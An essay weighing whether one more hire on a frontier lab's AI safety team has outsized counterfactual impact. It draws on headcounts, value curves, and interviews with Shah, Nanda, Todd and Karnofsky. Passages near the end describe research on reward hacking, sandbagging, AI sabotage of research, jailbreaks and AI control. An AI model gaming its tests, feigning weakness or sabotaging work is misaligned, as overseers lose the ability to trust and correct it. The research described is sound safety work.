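# Does one more hire on a frontier AI lab's safety team have an outsized effect?

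## What is being claimed, and by whom?

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ safety teams, whose main job is to reduce the harm that the companies' AI might do. These teams are small compared with the companies as a whole. Some safety team leads and career advisers argue that one more good researcher or engineer on such a team can make a large difference. Critics reply that the next applicant would do the same work, or that commercial incentives determine what the work achieves.

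The argument matters to a qualified engineer who wants to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe and has an offer from one of these teams. They could instead join a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, or a university group. To choose, they need to estimate what would change if they took the job and compare that with what they could do elsewhere. The quality of the team's work is not enough to decide, since the team might do that work anyway.

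### Inside a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Most jobs at such a company have little to do with safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, judges in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the overwhelming majority of roles speed up progress towards very powerful AI. Some do so directly, through capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable rather than safer. Sales, fundraising and communications roles do so indirectly, by making the company more successful.

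Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is a fair example of what safety staff do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In a February 2025 hiring post, Rohin Shah, who leads the team, described it as the company's main team for technical work on severe harms from AI. Part of the team works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Its methods include amplified oversight, in which AI helps people check the work of other AI, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Other members develop and carry out the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on which dangerous capabilities to watch for and what protections they require. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) expected the team to spend a growing share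 of its effort putting its research into practice.

"Safety" has no clear boundary. Other staff at the same company run tests before each launch to see whether a model will, for example, help a user write a suicide note. Information security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft. Governance staff write company policy and lobby governments. 80,000 Hours counts some governance and security jobs, along with technical research, among the roles that reduce catastrophic risk. The argument about one more hire is usually about the technical teams that work on severe harms, and a headcount that includes everyone who handles abuse or policy covers a larger and different group.

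### Average, marginal and counterfactual impact

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three quantities. If ten people on a safety team produce 100 units of value in a year, their average impact is 10 units each. If hiring an eleventh person raises the yearly total to 106, the marginal impact of that hire is 6 units. In this invented example, the marginal impact is below the average because the first ten people took the most promising projects, a pattern economists call diminishing returns.

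Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. If the lab would have given the job to a runner-up who would have added 5 units, the team gains only 1 unit from getting its first choice. If the job would have stayed vacant, it gains all 6. Replaceability is the name for this consideration: how far the next-best applicant would have done the same work. The people involved also have other things to do. The hire gives up a different job, and a runner-up who misses out takes one. Putting these together gives

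counterfactual impact = *m* − *p*·*r* − *a* + *p*·*d*

where *m* is what the hire adds to the team, *r* is what the runner-up would have added, *p* is the chance that the lab would have hired the runner-up, *a* is what the hire would have achieved elsewhere, and *d* is what the runner-up achieves elsewhere after losing the place. With *m* = 6, *r* = 5, *p* = 0.5, *a* = 3 and *d* = 2, the answer is 1.5 units, a long way below the average of 10.

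The answer need not be low. An engineer who builds tools that make ten colleagues a tenth more productive adds 10 units without running any projects, and if nobody else would have built the tools, most of that gain depends on hiring that engineer. The formula does show why an applicant can learn rather little from a team's achievements, however impressive. It also shows that "outsized" helps with the decision only if it means large compared with what the same person could do in their best alternative job.

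### Four premises

The step from "the team is small" to "one more person matters a great deal" needs more than the headcount. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The safety team is small.
2. A small team gains more from one more person than a large team does.
3. Without that person, nobody would have done the work as well.
4. The company uses the work.

The premises about size and returns concern only *m*. Even if both are true, a lab with a queue of equally good applicants would lose almost nothing if any one of them went elsewhere. The premise about use concerns how much a unit of work is worth. A monitoring technique that never reaches the company's models doesn't make them safer, though outside researchers may still learn from it if the lab publishes it. The premises therefore work more like numbers multiplied together than like separate points in favour, and a very low value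 for one can cancel out high values for the others.

"Small" also has several meanings in this debate, and they support different arguments. In a 2025 post, Shah describes the team as small relative to Google but says it sets an approach to AGI safety that applies across the whole company. This argument from leverage holds only as far as Google follows the approach. Another 2025 post from Google DeepMind advertised a new subteam for applied interpretability that was small in absolute terms. It would at first consist of the new hire and one colleague, Arthur Conmy, so the hire would have a lot of say in its direction.

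Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, estimated that across the whole field one or two thousand people work full time on the risk of losing control of AI, compared with between a hundred thousand and a million on capabilities. He gave the estimate in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The small number of people working on the problem, usually called its neglectedness, is a good reason to work on AI safety somewhere. It does not favour a lab over METR or a university, because a person who joins either of those also adds to that number.

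### Who argues from size

Shah makes the headcount argument most directly. In the 2025 post he wrote that people were by far the team's biggest resource bottleneck, so "new hires should expect to make a significant difference to our impact". The July 2026 post adds that much of the team's work would plausibly not have been done by anyone else. Shah has also defended lab safety teams in general. In an interview recorded in December 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he told the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that they are "probably the biggest force" in what happens technically to make AI systems safe. He stressed at the start of the interview that the opinions were his alone.

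Shah knows the work firsthand, but he is also recruiting, and both posts in which he makes his argument are job advertisements. He has been fairly open about his possible bias. When he compared his team's output with that of other labs and preferred his team's, he added "of course I would say that", since he has so much influence over what the team does.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and reports to Shah, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that large companies "are not efficient markets internally", so useful safety measures can go undone for a long time, even when no one objects to them, because it is nobody's job to notice. That reasoning would apply to a safety team of eight, roughly the size of Nanda's own at the time, or to one of eighty, as long as the company still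 missed things. He did mention the small size of the field, but only to explain his own career. He entered interpretability when the field was tiny, and people who join a fast-growing field early can quickly become some of its most experienced members. The subteam advertisement, for a group under Nanda, comes closer to an argument from headcount, but it promises only a voice in the team's plans. None of this amounts to a general claim by Nanda that small teams make for large individual effects.

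Nanda also has an interest in recruiting. During the interview, he passed on a colleague's appeal for good engineers and invited suitable listeners to email him.

### The verdict of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours publishes career guides, gives free one-to-one advice and runs a job board that lists openings at frontier labs. It published its guide to working at a frontier AI company in June 2023 and substantially updated it in August 2024. The guide's recommendation is "it's complicated", and it draws on three surveys of people whom the organisation regards as experts.

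The verdict covers every kind of lab job, from sales to alignment research, but 80,000 Hours rates the safety roles much more highly than the headline suggests. For people who fit them well, it considers some of these roles "probably among the highest-impact jobs out there". It argues mainly that labs offer stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than a researcher could find outside, and that they struggle to fill these posts because the work demands great skill and a thorough grasp of the risks. It also holds that a person in such a role can reduce risk even while the company as a whole increases it. It advises against most other lab jobs unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. The answer therefore depends partly on the job and the company, and partly on how well a person can keep judging the work once they are paid to do it.

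In the May 2026 interview, almost two years after the update, Todd again said that whether people worried about safety should go to the labs was complicated. He thought labs were among the best places in the world for alignment research and the best placed to put the results into their products, though he pointed to Redwood Research, a nonprofit, as proof that outsiders can do excellent work too. He came close to the premise about small teams when he said that the first few safety-minded people inside a company that otherwise cares little can pick up the easiest gains, because returns diminish. But he thought that few people could last in such a place, and he warned applicants to question their motives, because it is very convenient to conclude that the best thing one can do for the world is to join a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well.

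Todd also suggested why people disagree. Those who think catastrophe is very likely and alignment research is close to hopeless tend to see an indefinite pause in AI development as the only option, and a lab job either doesn't help achieve that or makes it harder. People who expect AI to arrive regardless, and think humanity will probably avoid catastrophe, want to improve the odds at the margin and view lab jobs much more favorably. If he is right, two people could agree on all the headcount figures and still give the engineer opposite advice.

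### The critics, and what each side can see

The critics object to different things. Remmelt argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that technical safety research at the labs does net harm, and has pressed 80,000 Hours to stop listing lab jobs, including commercial ones such as product engineering and IT support. The organisation took down one listing and, by Remmelt's account, changed little else. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, takes a narrower position in 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, a compilation of podcast excerpts. He argues against working at AI companies except in some safety roles, and that exception may well cover the engineer's offer.

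In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson starts from the same fact as Shah, the small number of safety staff, but takes it as a sign that the companies' spending does not match their talk. Both readings can be true. But if a company keeps its safety team small because it cares little about the results, the small size that makes a new hire look valuable is also a reason to doubt that the company will use the work.

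Most of the critics work outside the labs. They can read the published papers and policies, but they cannot easily tell which safety measures a team got into a product or which ones a manager turned down. Insiders see more, but mostly of their own company. Shah conceded that a proper comparison of the labs' safety teams would need to include their unpublished work, which is hard to estimate even from his position.

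The insiders have a financial interest in their view, since lab staff draw high salaries and often hold shares. 80,000 Hours cautions that employees are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", but it also has ties to the industry. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving. It discloses in its guide that the funder's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours also thanks Shah for feedback on the guide, and Nanda credits a call with one of its advisers with helping steer him into the field. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but they make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Critics who want AI development to stop have their own reason to discount the good a lab job might do.

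Some former lab employees had reason to keep quiet, though they should otherwise be the best witnesses because they have inside knowledge and no salary to protect. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed.

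## How small are the safety teams, and what follows from their size?

Public counts of the labs' safety staff vary widely. For OpenAI alone, a 2025 survey lists 15 technical safety researchers, while a court witness in 2026 spoke of about 200 safety staff. Both numbers may be roughly right, because they cover different jobs. How much one more hire appears to matter, based on team size, depends on which number is used.

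### The counts

In a March 2026 column, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's short summary, *Safety's rounding error*. She called her figures "a rough estimate", and Mentat notes that the column doesn't explain how she counted or what qualified as a safety role. The teams also vary widely in size, since Mentat cites reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes those numbers, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

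The count of 200 at OpenAI also has a better source. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee, gave it as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The trial was under way in May 2026, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described its central question as whether Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. A live-blog entry from the trial, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, lists the groups that Kolter described:

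- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which handles the company's framework for dangerous capabilities
- alignment
- model policy, which writes the document on how OpenAI's models should behave
- several teams that carry out investigations

The only figures for the size of xAI's safety team are hearsay. A commenter on an online forum wrote in 2025 that the team had three people, and later said the number came from someone who worked at the company. Another commenter pointed to an advertisement that suggested the team was trying to double to six.

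*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time on technical safety and 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the full-time equivalent staff at each. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* (2023) gave an earlier figure of around 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000.

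| Date | Where | Count | Who is included | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Whole field | About 400 | People working directly on existential risk from AI, three quarters of them technical | Estimate with a wide interval | *New 80,000 Hours estimate* |
| 2025 | xAI | 3 | "Safety team", undefined | Hearsay from an employee | Forum comment |
| September 2025 | Four labs | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 | Technical safety FTEs; the survey lists 10 governance FTEs each at OpenAI and DeepMind separately | Outsider's estimate from public material | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
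| September 2025 | Whole field | About 600 technical, 500 other | FTEs at organisations that the compiler judged to work on AI safety | As above | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI | About 373 of more than 11,000 | Full-time safety staff, undefined | Columnist's tally | Olson, as reported by Mentat |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | About 200 | Alignment, evaluations, guardrails, preparedness, model policy, investigations | Court testimony | *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* |
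| May 2026 | Whole field | 1,000 to 2,000 | People working full time on the risk of losing control of AI | Spoken estimate | Benjamin Todd |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | About 5,300 | All employees, for scale | Securities filing | EconoTimes |

### Why they disagree

Most of the gap at OpenAI probably arises because the two figures count different groups of people. The survey's compiler meant to count teams that work full time on technical safety research. Kolter's figure of 200 includes people who build product safeguards, write policy and investigate incidents. Adding the survey's 10 governance FTEs at OpenAI brings its total to only 25, so the figures remain far apart even when both cover policy.

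Some of the gap may also be error. Readers of the survey found its numbers for the labs surprisingly low, and one thought Google DeepMind's team had passed 40. The compiler accepted that the labs might have more people than the survey showed, since they were growing fast and many of their staff work on safety only part of the time. Another reader noticed that the new survey had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true current total was 50–100% higher than the survey's, which would put the technical field at 930 to 1,240 people. But this inference is weak, because much of the revision came from a new method that gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding.

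The survey also overcounts in places. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. It credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 non-technical FTEs, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very powerful AI.

The counts also go out of date quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October 2026 that it had filed to go public. Citing that filing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reported about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Anthropic alone therefore had almost half as many staff as all four labs in Olson's March tally. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president as Johannes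 Heidecke, its head of safety, left. Anyone who repeats Kolter's count now has to decide which researchers in the merged organisation are safety staff.

By any of these counts, the teams are small compared with their companies. Whether they are small in absolute terms depends on the lab and the definition of a safety team. Joining a team of three is very different from joining one of 200.

### Who the labs are hiring

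Job advertisements give a rough idea of where the companies are growing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the roles that the leading labs had open in early March 2026. Their analysis, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles were the largest category at both companies, having risen in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

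Research here includes capabilities work, so safety research can be only part of it. OpenAI's 21 open roles in chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. These figures don't show how many of those 50 were in safety. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and that open roles show whom a company is looking for rather than whom it employs.

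The advertisements suggest that safety staff will become a smaller share of both companies unless their teams grow unusually fast. This decline would matter a great deal under one account of how a team's size affects its value, and not at all under another.

### Three ways that value could depend on size

Whether a small team gains more from one more person than a large team does depends on how the value of the team's work, *V*, changes with the number of people on it, *S*. Nobody has measured this relationship for an AI safety team, so the curves below are assumptions, useful for seeing what would follow if each were true.

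The usual way to model diminishing returns in research is a logarithm:

*V* = *k* ln *S*

The constant *k* stands for how much the team's work matters. Each doubling of the team adds the same value. The ninth member adds *k*(ln 9 − ln 8), or 0.118*k*. The 201st adds *k*(ln 201 − ln 200), or 0.005*k*, about 1/24 as much. Neel Nanda's interpretability team had roughly eight people in September 2025, and Kolter's count for OpenAI was 200, so this comparison is close to a real choice between two employers.

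The formula doesn't include the company's total headcount, so a team of eight gains as much from a ninth member at a company of 500 as at one of 50,000. If the logarithm is right, what a new hire would add depends only on the size of the team, and Olson's 3.4% has no bearing on it. The estimate therefore depends heavily on who counts as part of the team. By the survey's count, OpenAI's next safety hire would be the 16th and would add 0.065*k*, 13 times what the 201st would add.

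The comparison also assumes that *k* is the same for both teams, which it may not be. Rohin Shah's point that his team sets a safety approach for all of Google is about *k*. If the company follows the approach, each piece of the team's work counts for more at a larger company, regardless of the team's size.

A different assumption is that value follows the safety team's share of all staff:

*V* = *K* × *S*/(*S* + *C*)

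Here *C* is the number of other employees and *K* is again a constant. This formula could be roughly right if safety staff have an effect mainly by having a say in company decisions, or if everyone else produces work that somebody has to check. Returns are then nearly constant while the team is a small part of the company. Subtracting the survey's 40 safety researchers from Anthropic's September total leaves 5,260 other employees. With that many, the 201st safety hire is worth 93% as much as the ninth.

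Under this assumption, one more hire on a safety team of a given size adds less at a larger company. When Anthropic had 940 staff, adding one person to a safety team of 40 would have raised the team's share of staff by about 0.10 percentage points. At 5,300 staff, the same hire raises it by 0.019 points, about a fifth as much. (The team has surely grown in the meantime, but at this scale that hardly changes the result.) So if safety staff are a tiny fraction of a huge company, that is a reason to expect a smaller effect from one more hire.

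Three people may also be too few to test a model before launch, build monitoring for it and argue with product managers, all in the same month. If a team needs a critical mass, its value rises slowly at first as it grows, then quickly, then slowly again. One curve with this shape is *V* = *K* × *S*²/(*S*² + 20²), where *V* is the team's value, *S* is its size and *K* is the maximum value. The curve reaches half its maximum at 20 people, a number invented for this example. On this curve, the fourth member adds about half as much as the ninth.

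| Value of a hire, with the ninth member set at 1 | 4th member | 9th member | 201st member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 2.44 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Share of staff, with 5,260 others | 1.00 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Critical mass, half of maximum at 20 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.003 |

The curves differ most at the extremes. A fourth person at xAI could add a lot or very little, and a 201st at OpenAI could add almost as much as the ninth or next to nothing. For a team of a few dozen, such as Google DeepMind's, we have an insider's guess. In a footnote to his 2025 hiring post, Shah guessed that increasing the number of people by any percentage up to 25% (seven or eight people, on the survey's count of 30) would do about ten times as much good as increasing computing power by the same percentage. He added that if the team grew by much more than that in a short time, the marginal person could make things worse. His guess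 doesn't give the absolute value of a hire, but it suggests that the team was well short of the flat part of the curve and could absorb only a limited number of people at once.

A logarithmic curve seems the most reasonable default for research, because a sensible team lead starts with the best projects. The share curve is probably a closer fit for staff who review launches, because the amount to review grows with the company. Most lab safety teams do both kinds of work, so it helps for a candidate to ask which kind the job involves.

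### Which team is the relevant one?

So far *S* has meant the people on one team. That is right for work that only the company can use, such as fitting a monitor to its own models, but it is too narrow for published research, because a finding about how language models work is useful to everyone whether it comes from Google DeepMind or a university.

Interpretability shows how much this matters. The survey puts ten organisations in that category, with 122 FTEs in total, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at a company called Goodfire. Google DeepMind is in a different category, so adding Nanda's team of eight makes 130. A new hire on that team is its ninth member and about the 131st person in the subfield. For a result that any of the 130 could have published, the logarithm gives 0.008*k* instead of 0.118*k*, about 15 times less. *k* should be larger here, since every lab can use the result,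 but the hire's effect no longer depends on the small size of Nanda's team.

In practice the right number is somewhere in between. Researchers at different organisations don't duplicate each other exactly, and staff inside a lab can run experiments on unreleased models that outsiders never see. The relevant *S* is the number of people who could do much the same work, which varies by project and can't be read from team size alone.

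The same difficulty arises when the labs are compared with outside employers. In the survey, METR has 31 technical FTEs, Redwood Research has 10 and the UK AI Security Institute has 50. If *k* is the same everywhere, the next hire would add 0.095*k* at Redwood, 0.033*k* at Google DeepMind, 0.032*k* at METR and 0.020*k* at the institute. On size alone, the engineer with several offers should join Redwood and has no reason to prefer Google DeepMind to METR. The case for joining a lab therefore depends on *k* being larger there, which means better access to models and a real chance that the company will use the work.

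### The neglectedness argument

People who argue from the small number of safety researchers often count the whole field, and compare it with the much larger number of people who make AI more capable. In a forum discussion about programmes that train AI safety researchers, a commenter used invented numbers to answer the worry that some graduates go into capabilities research. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of ten to one. If a programme sends 500 people to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls to seven to one, which the commenter considered a clear improvement.

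The conclusion assumes that what matters is the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. If the difference mattered instead, nothing would have changed, since capabilities researchers still outnumber safety researchers by 9,000. The ratio is the better measure if progress on each side grows with the logarithm of its numbers. In that case safety gains ln 1.5, or 0.41, and capabilities gain ln 1.05, or 0.049. The programme then does good overall unless a given proportional increase in capabilities research does more than about eight times as much harm as the same increase in safety research does good. Some people think the harm is that large. Others object to sorting researchers into two groups, because techniques that make a model do what its users want also make it more useful, so the people who develop them belong partly in both.

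The imbalance is probably much larger than ten to one. Todd's estimates for the two groups imply a ratio of between 50 to one and 1,000 to one.

Neglectedness is compatible with the share curve, on which a bigger company makes each safety hire count for less. On that curve, one more safety researcher raises *V* by about *C*/*S* times as much as one more employee elsewhere in the company lowers it. With 5,260 others and 40 safety researchers, that is about 130 times as much. As the rest of the company grows, both effects shrink, but the ratio between them rises. Neglectedness is therefore a strong reason to choose a safety job over a capabilities job, but it doesn't show that the safety job has a large effect.

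All of these calculations treat researchers as interchangeable, which they are not. In the comments on an earlier version of the survey, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), a reader applied Price's law, a rule of thumb that the square root of the number of contributors produces half of the output. In a field of 400 people, 20 would do half the work, and each would contribute on average 19 times as much as each of the other 380. The reader offered this only as a possibility, and nobody has tested it on AI safety. If it is even roughly true, the difference between two candidates can matter nearly as much as the difference between joining a team of eight and a team of 200 on the logarithmic curve.

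## What can one more researcher change, and would someone else have done it?

Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah have both described how safety work leads to changes in Google's Gemini models, and in both accounts Google DeepMind has more good safety ideas than it can use. A new hire's effect therefore depends largely on whether they help get ideas into the models, and on whether the next applicant would have helped just as much.

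### Work that nobody opposes and nobody does

Nanda's point that large companies are not efficient markets internally corrects his earlier view that a safety team could change very little. He had assumed that someone must already be working on any safety measure that would make money, and that nobody would allow one that wouldn't. In his September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called this "incredibly wrong". Share prices are hard to beat because many people earn their living by looking for mistakes in them, but hardly anyone inside a company is paid to look for its mistakes, least of all on safety.

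In a company of more than about a thousand people, no single person decides everything. Each manager looks after one concern, and disagreements go up the hierarchy until they reach someone who can settle them. These managers are busy, and people in machine learning tend to fix the problems they can already see and distrust predictions about future ones. Nanda considers this approach sensible in many contexts, but safety problems can be subtle and slow to solve. A specialist who looks for them can find work that nobody objects to and some people would welcome.

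The specialist can also start early. When a problem turns up just before a launch, engineers usually add training examples of the right behaviour. Nanda thinks this often works but would fail for something like deception, and the deadline leaves little time to develop a better fix. A safety team that expects the problem six or twelve months ahead can have one ready. Google's Frontier Safety Framework can create demand for such fixes in advance. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the framework's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, Nanda said, people became keen to develop protections before the danger was real.

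All this is good reason to believe that gaps exist, but it is less clear whether a newcomer could recognise one, because staff may have left something undone on purpose. Shah gave an example in his own interview with 80,000 Hours. Outsiders used to cite jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what it should refuse, as proof that companies were bad at aligning their models. Shah said Google DeepMind "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks" because it didn't think its models were capable enough for serious misuse. Now that misuse could be serious, the company wants research on how to stop jailbreaks.

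### Getting a technique into Gemini

Most people on Nanda's team don't negotiate with decision makers. A few senior people do that, among them Shah and his manager, Anca Dragan, and the rest supply them with evidence and finished code. Busy managers are much more likely to accept code that already works than to lend engineers to write it. According to Nanda's interview, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about four things:

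- whether the technique solves a problem that matters to them
- whether it has side effects, such as a cybercrime monitor that also goes off on innocent requests
- how much it adds to the cost of running the model
- how hard it is to build into the existing systems

Academic papers often ignore a technique's side effects, and many researchers forget how hard it can be to add the technique to an existing system. Golden Gate Claude was a version of Anthropic's model that researchers made bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly by strengthening one concept inside it. Nanda imagined a "Golden Rule Gemini", with the concept of being ethical strengthened instead. This would add very little to the model's computation, but someone would have to change highly optimised code that many other teams use, and those teams would have to check whether the change affected them. A filter that runs only on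 the model's finished text is much easier to add.

These tests give lab staff an advantage over outsiders. Nanda's colleagues know which evaluations the Gemini team trusts, including some that aren't public, and they can try a technique on the model itself. He advises outside researchers to aim for results convincing enough that a lab's safety team will do the remaining work. If he is right, adding one more person to that team also makes outside research more valuable.

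### Ideas are less scarce than people who can land them

In the December 2025 interview, Shah explained why even good safety techniques aren't adopted right away. Gemini is a single set of weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly and speaking many languages. A change that improves safety can make something unrelated worse, and nobody can predict what. Google DeepMind could do "many, many, many things" to improve safety, but for this reason it can do only a few at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to change, though they can't solve every problem.

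This has changed whom Shah wants to hire. Over the previous year or two, his team had begun to need people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who look for the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Wiblin summarised the bottleneck as implementation rather than ideas. Software engineering had become more important relative to machine learning research, though Shah still wanted people with enough judgement to test their own work properly.

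One of his team's papers on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, illustrates the difficulty. A model that has to write a program might first write tests that are easy to pass, then write code that passes only those tests. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the finished code also teaches the model to write easy tests. The team instead rewarded each step according to how useful it looked to an overseer at the time, so the model gained nothing by setting up a trick for later. The method works even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick, but it can discourage brilliant moves that the overseer doesn't understand. When Wiblin asked whether companies might use it soon, Shah thought it plausible. He said the method matters only once companies train models on long tasks with many steps, and it wasn't clear how serious reward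 hacking had become there. If it did become a big problem, he thought companies should quite plausibly use the method already. He guessed that it might even make models more capable, though it would need much more human feedback. By Nanda's tests, it was still unclear whether the problem mattered enough yet and whether the method's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team has ten techniques, and each has a 70% chance of passing each of Nanda's four tests, independently. Each technique then has a 24% chance of adoption, so the team can expect 2.4 adoptions. A researcher who invents an eleventh technique adds 0.24 expected adoptions. An engineer who makes sure that all ten pass the implementation test raises each one's chance to 34%, which adds about 1.0. But if the company can adopt only two changes that year, either hire would do little more than improve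 the choice of which two to adopt. The most valuable person would then be someone who enables the company to adopt a third.

Nanda described a small engineering team, run by Vikrant Varma, that works only on speeding up research for the rest of the AGI safety team. Google already has plenty of good software, but a small group with unusual needs can still gain a lot from custom tools. He called the engineers "super impactful" but gave no measurement, and he was helping to recruit for them at the time. If Shah is right about the bottleneck, their tools matter most when they speed up the testing and coding that adoption requires, because faster research alone would mainly add to the backlog of research waiting to be adopted.

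New ideas can still matter a lot, but they need not come from inside a lab. Shah said that AI control, developed at Redwood Research, was probably the outside work that had helped Google DeepMind most. Its aim is to keep a model from doing serious harm even if the model is trying to. His team had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's distinction between trusted and untrusted models, and its way of testing safeguards, changed how he thought about the task. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025), a forum post by someone about to join a lab's safety team, goes further, arguing that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs and reached them later.

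### Can a researcher steer the company?

Shah's team cannot veto a launch. If he thinks something is wrong, he takes it to Dragan, who also co-leads the later stage of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she advises the next level up not to release the model. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. Shah thinks a safety team should give decision makers the right information rather than hold power over them, an approach that suits a company whose leaders want to listen.

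Beth Barnes, who leads METR, doubts that researchers can do much to change such decisions, according to Wiblin in the interview with Nanda. Many technical people join a lab hoping to influence its leaders, but that takes specialised skill in talking to everyone involved and building agreement. Researchers spend most of their time on research and may not be good at internal politics. She also thinks many of them might find some lines of research easier outside a lab, where they can choose their own priorities.

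Nanda saw "some truth" in this, but answered that most researchers don't need to steer anything because they can strengthen the few people who do. That is a good reply to Barnes, but it makes a new hire's effect depend on whether those few stay and keep management's trust. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that in spring 2024 many safety-focused employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI after losing confidence that its leaders would prioritize safety enough. A junior researcher who had relied on one of them as an advocate would have needed to find another.

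### Projects on the list and projects in use

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic that year, named 39 projects he would like to see happen. He said AI safety used to consist mainly of theory and persuasion, and people could rarely tell whether they were succeeding. Researchers can now train a model to deceive, try a remedy and see whether the deception stops.

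One remedy he liked is to tell a model during training that reward hacking is fine, and to tell it the opposite once it is in use, in the hope that it doesn't learn to cheat against its instructions. He said this apparently works to some extent. He also wanted people to test whether models can pretend to be less capable than they are, and to design security that stops AI systems from sabotaging the research they carry out.

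In Wiblin's excerpts from the interview, Karnofsky says he is "not exactly a neutral party here" because of his job and his marriage to Anthropic's president. He also says that other organisations do amazing work and that not everyone who cares about safety should join Anthropic. The 39 items on his list are things he wants done, not vacancies, and people had already started some of them. The list supports the view that useful work is plentiful, but it weakens the case that any one person is hard to replace. He praises these projects for having a clear goal, a manager and a way to tell whether they succeeded, and the next-best candidate could do such projects nearly as well. The neglected opportunities that Nanda describes depend more on the individual, since somebody has to notice them first.

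Karnofsky also described two times a safety policy changed what Anthropic did. In 2023, the company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections it needs as its models become more dangerous. The security team immediately said it needed more staff to comply, and got them. Later, to meet its own standard for preventing help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make jailbreaks much harder. The classifiers are an example of safety research becoming a working safeguard, though they don't change the model itself. Karnofsky credited the policy with getting a busy company to finish the work. He didn't say how many people built the classifiers, so we can't tell from his account what one more would have added.

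The evidence from Google DeepMind is thinner. Arthur Conmy's applied interpretability team set out to build tools for models that customers use, but in September 2025 Nanda described what the team had learned, not a tool that had reached users. In a comment on the forum post, another lab researcher credited unusual freedom for a paper on sparse autoencoders, which find concepts inside a model, and wrote that it "would not have happened otherwise". The commenter warned that this experience was probably unrepresentative, and the result was a paper rather than a change to a product.

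### Would the runner-up have done the same?

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports that many more people want to join lab safety teams than the labs can hire. Its author was unsure how much worse the next-best applicant would be, and expected that most new hires would make a difference by speeding up an existing research agenda. The author also saw some benefit in the competition, since the alternative might be a lab full of people who care more about status than safety.

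80,000 Hours argues the other side in its guide, which predates the forum post and addresses people who excuse harmful lab work on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. It argues that although hiring is imperfect, an offer is evidence that the candidate would do the job better than the next person in line. It also argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight.

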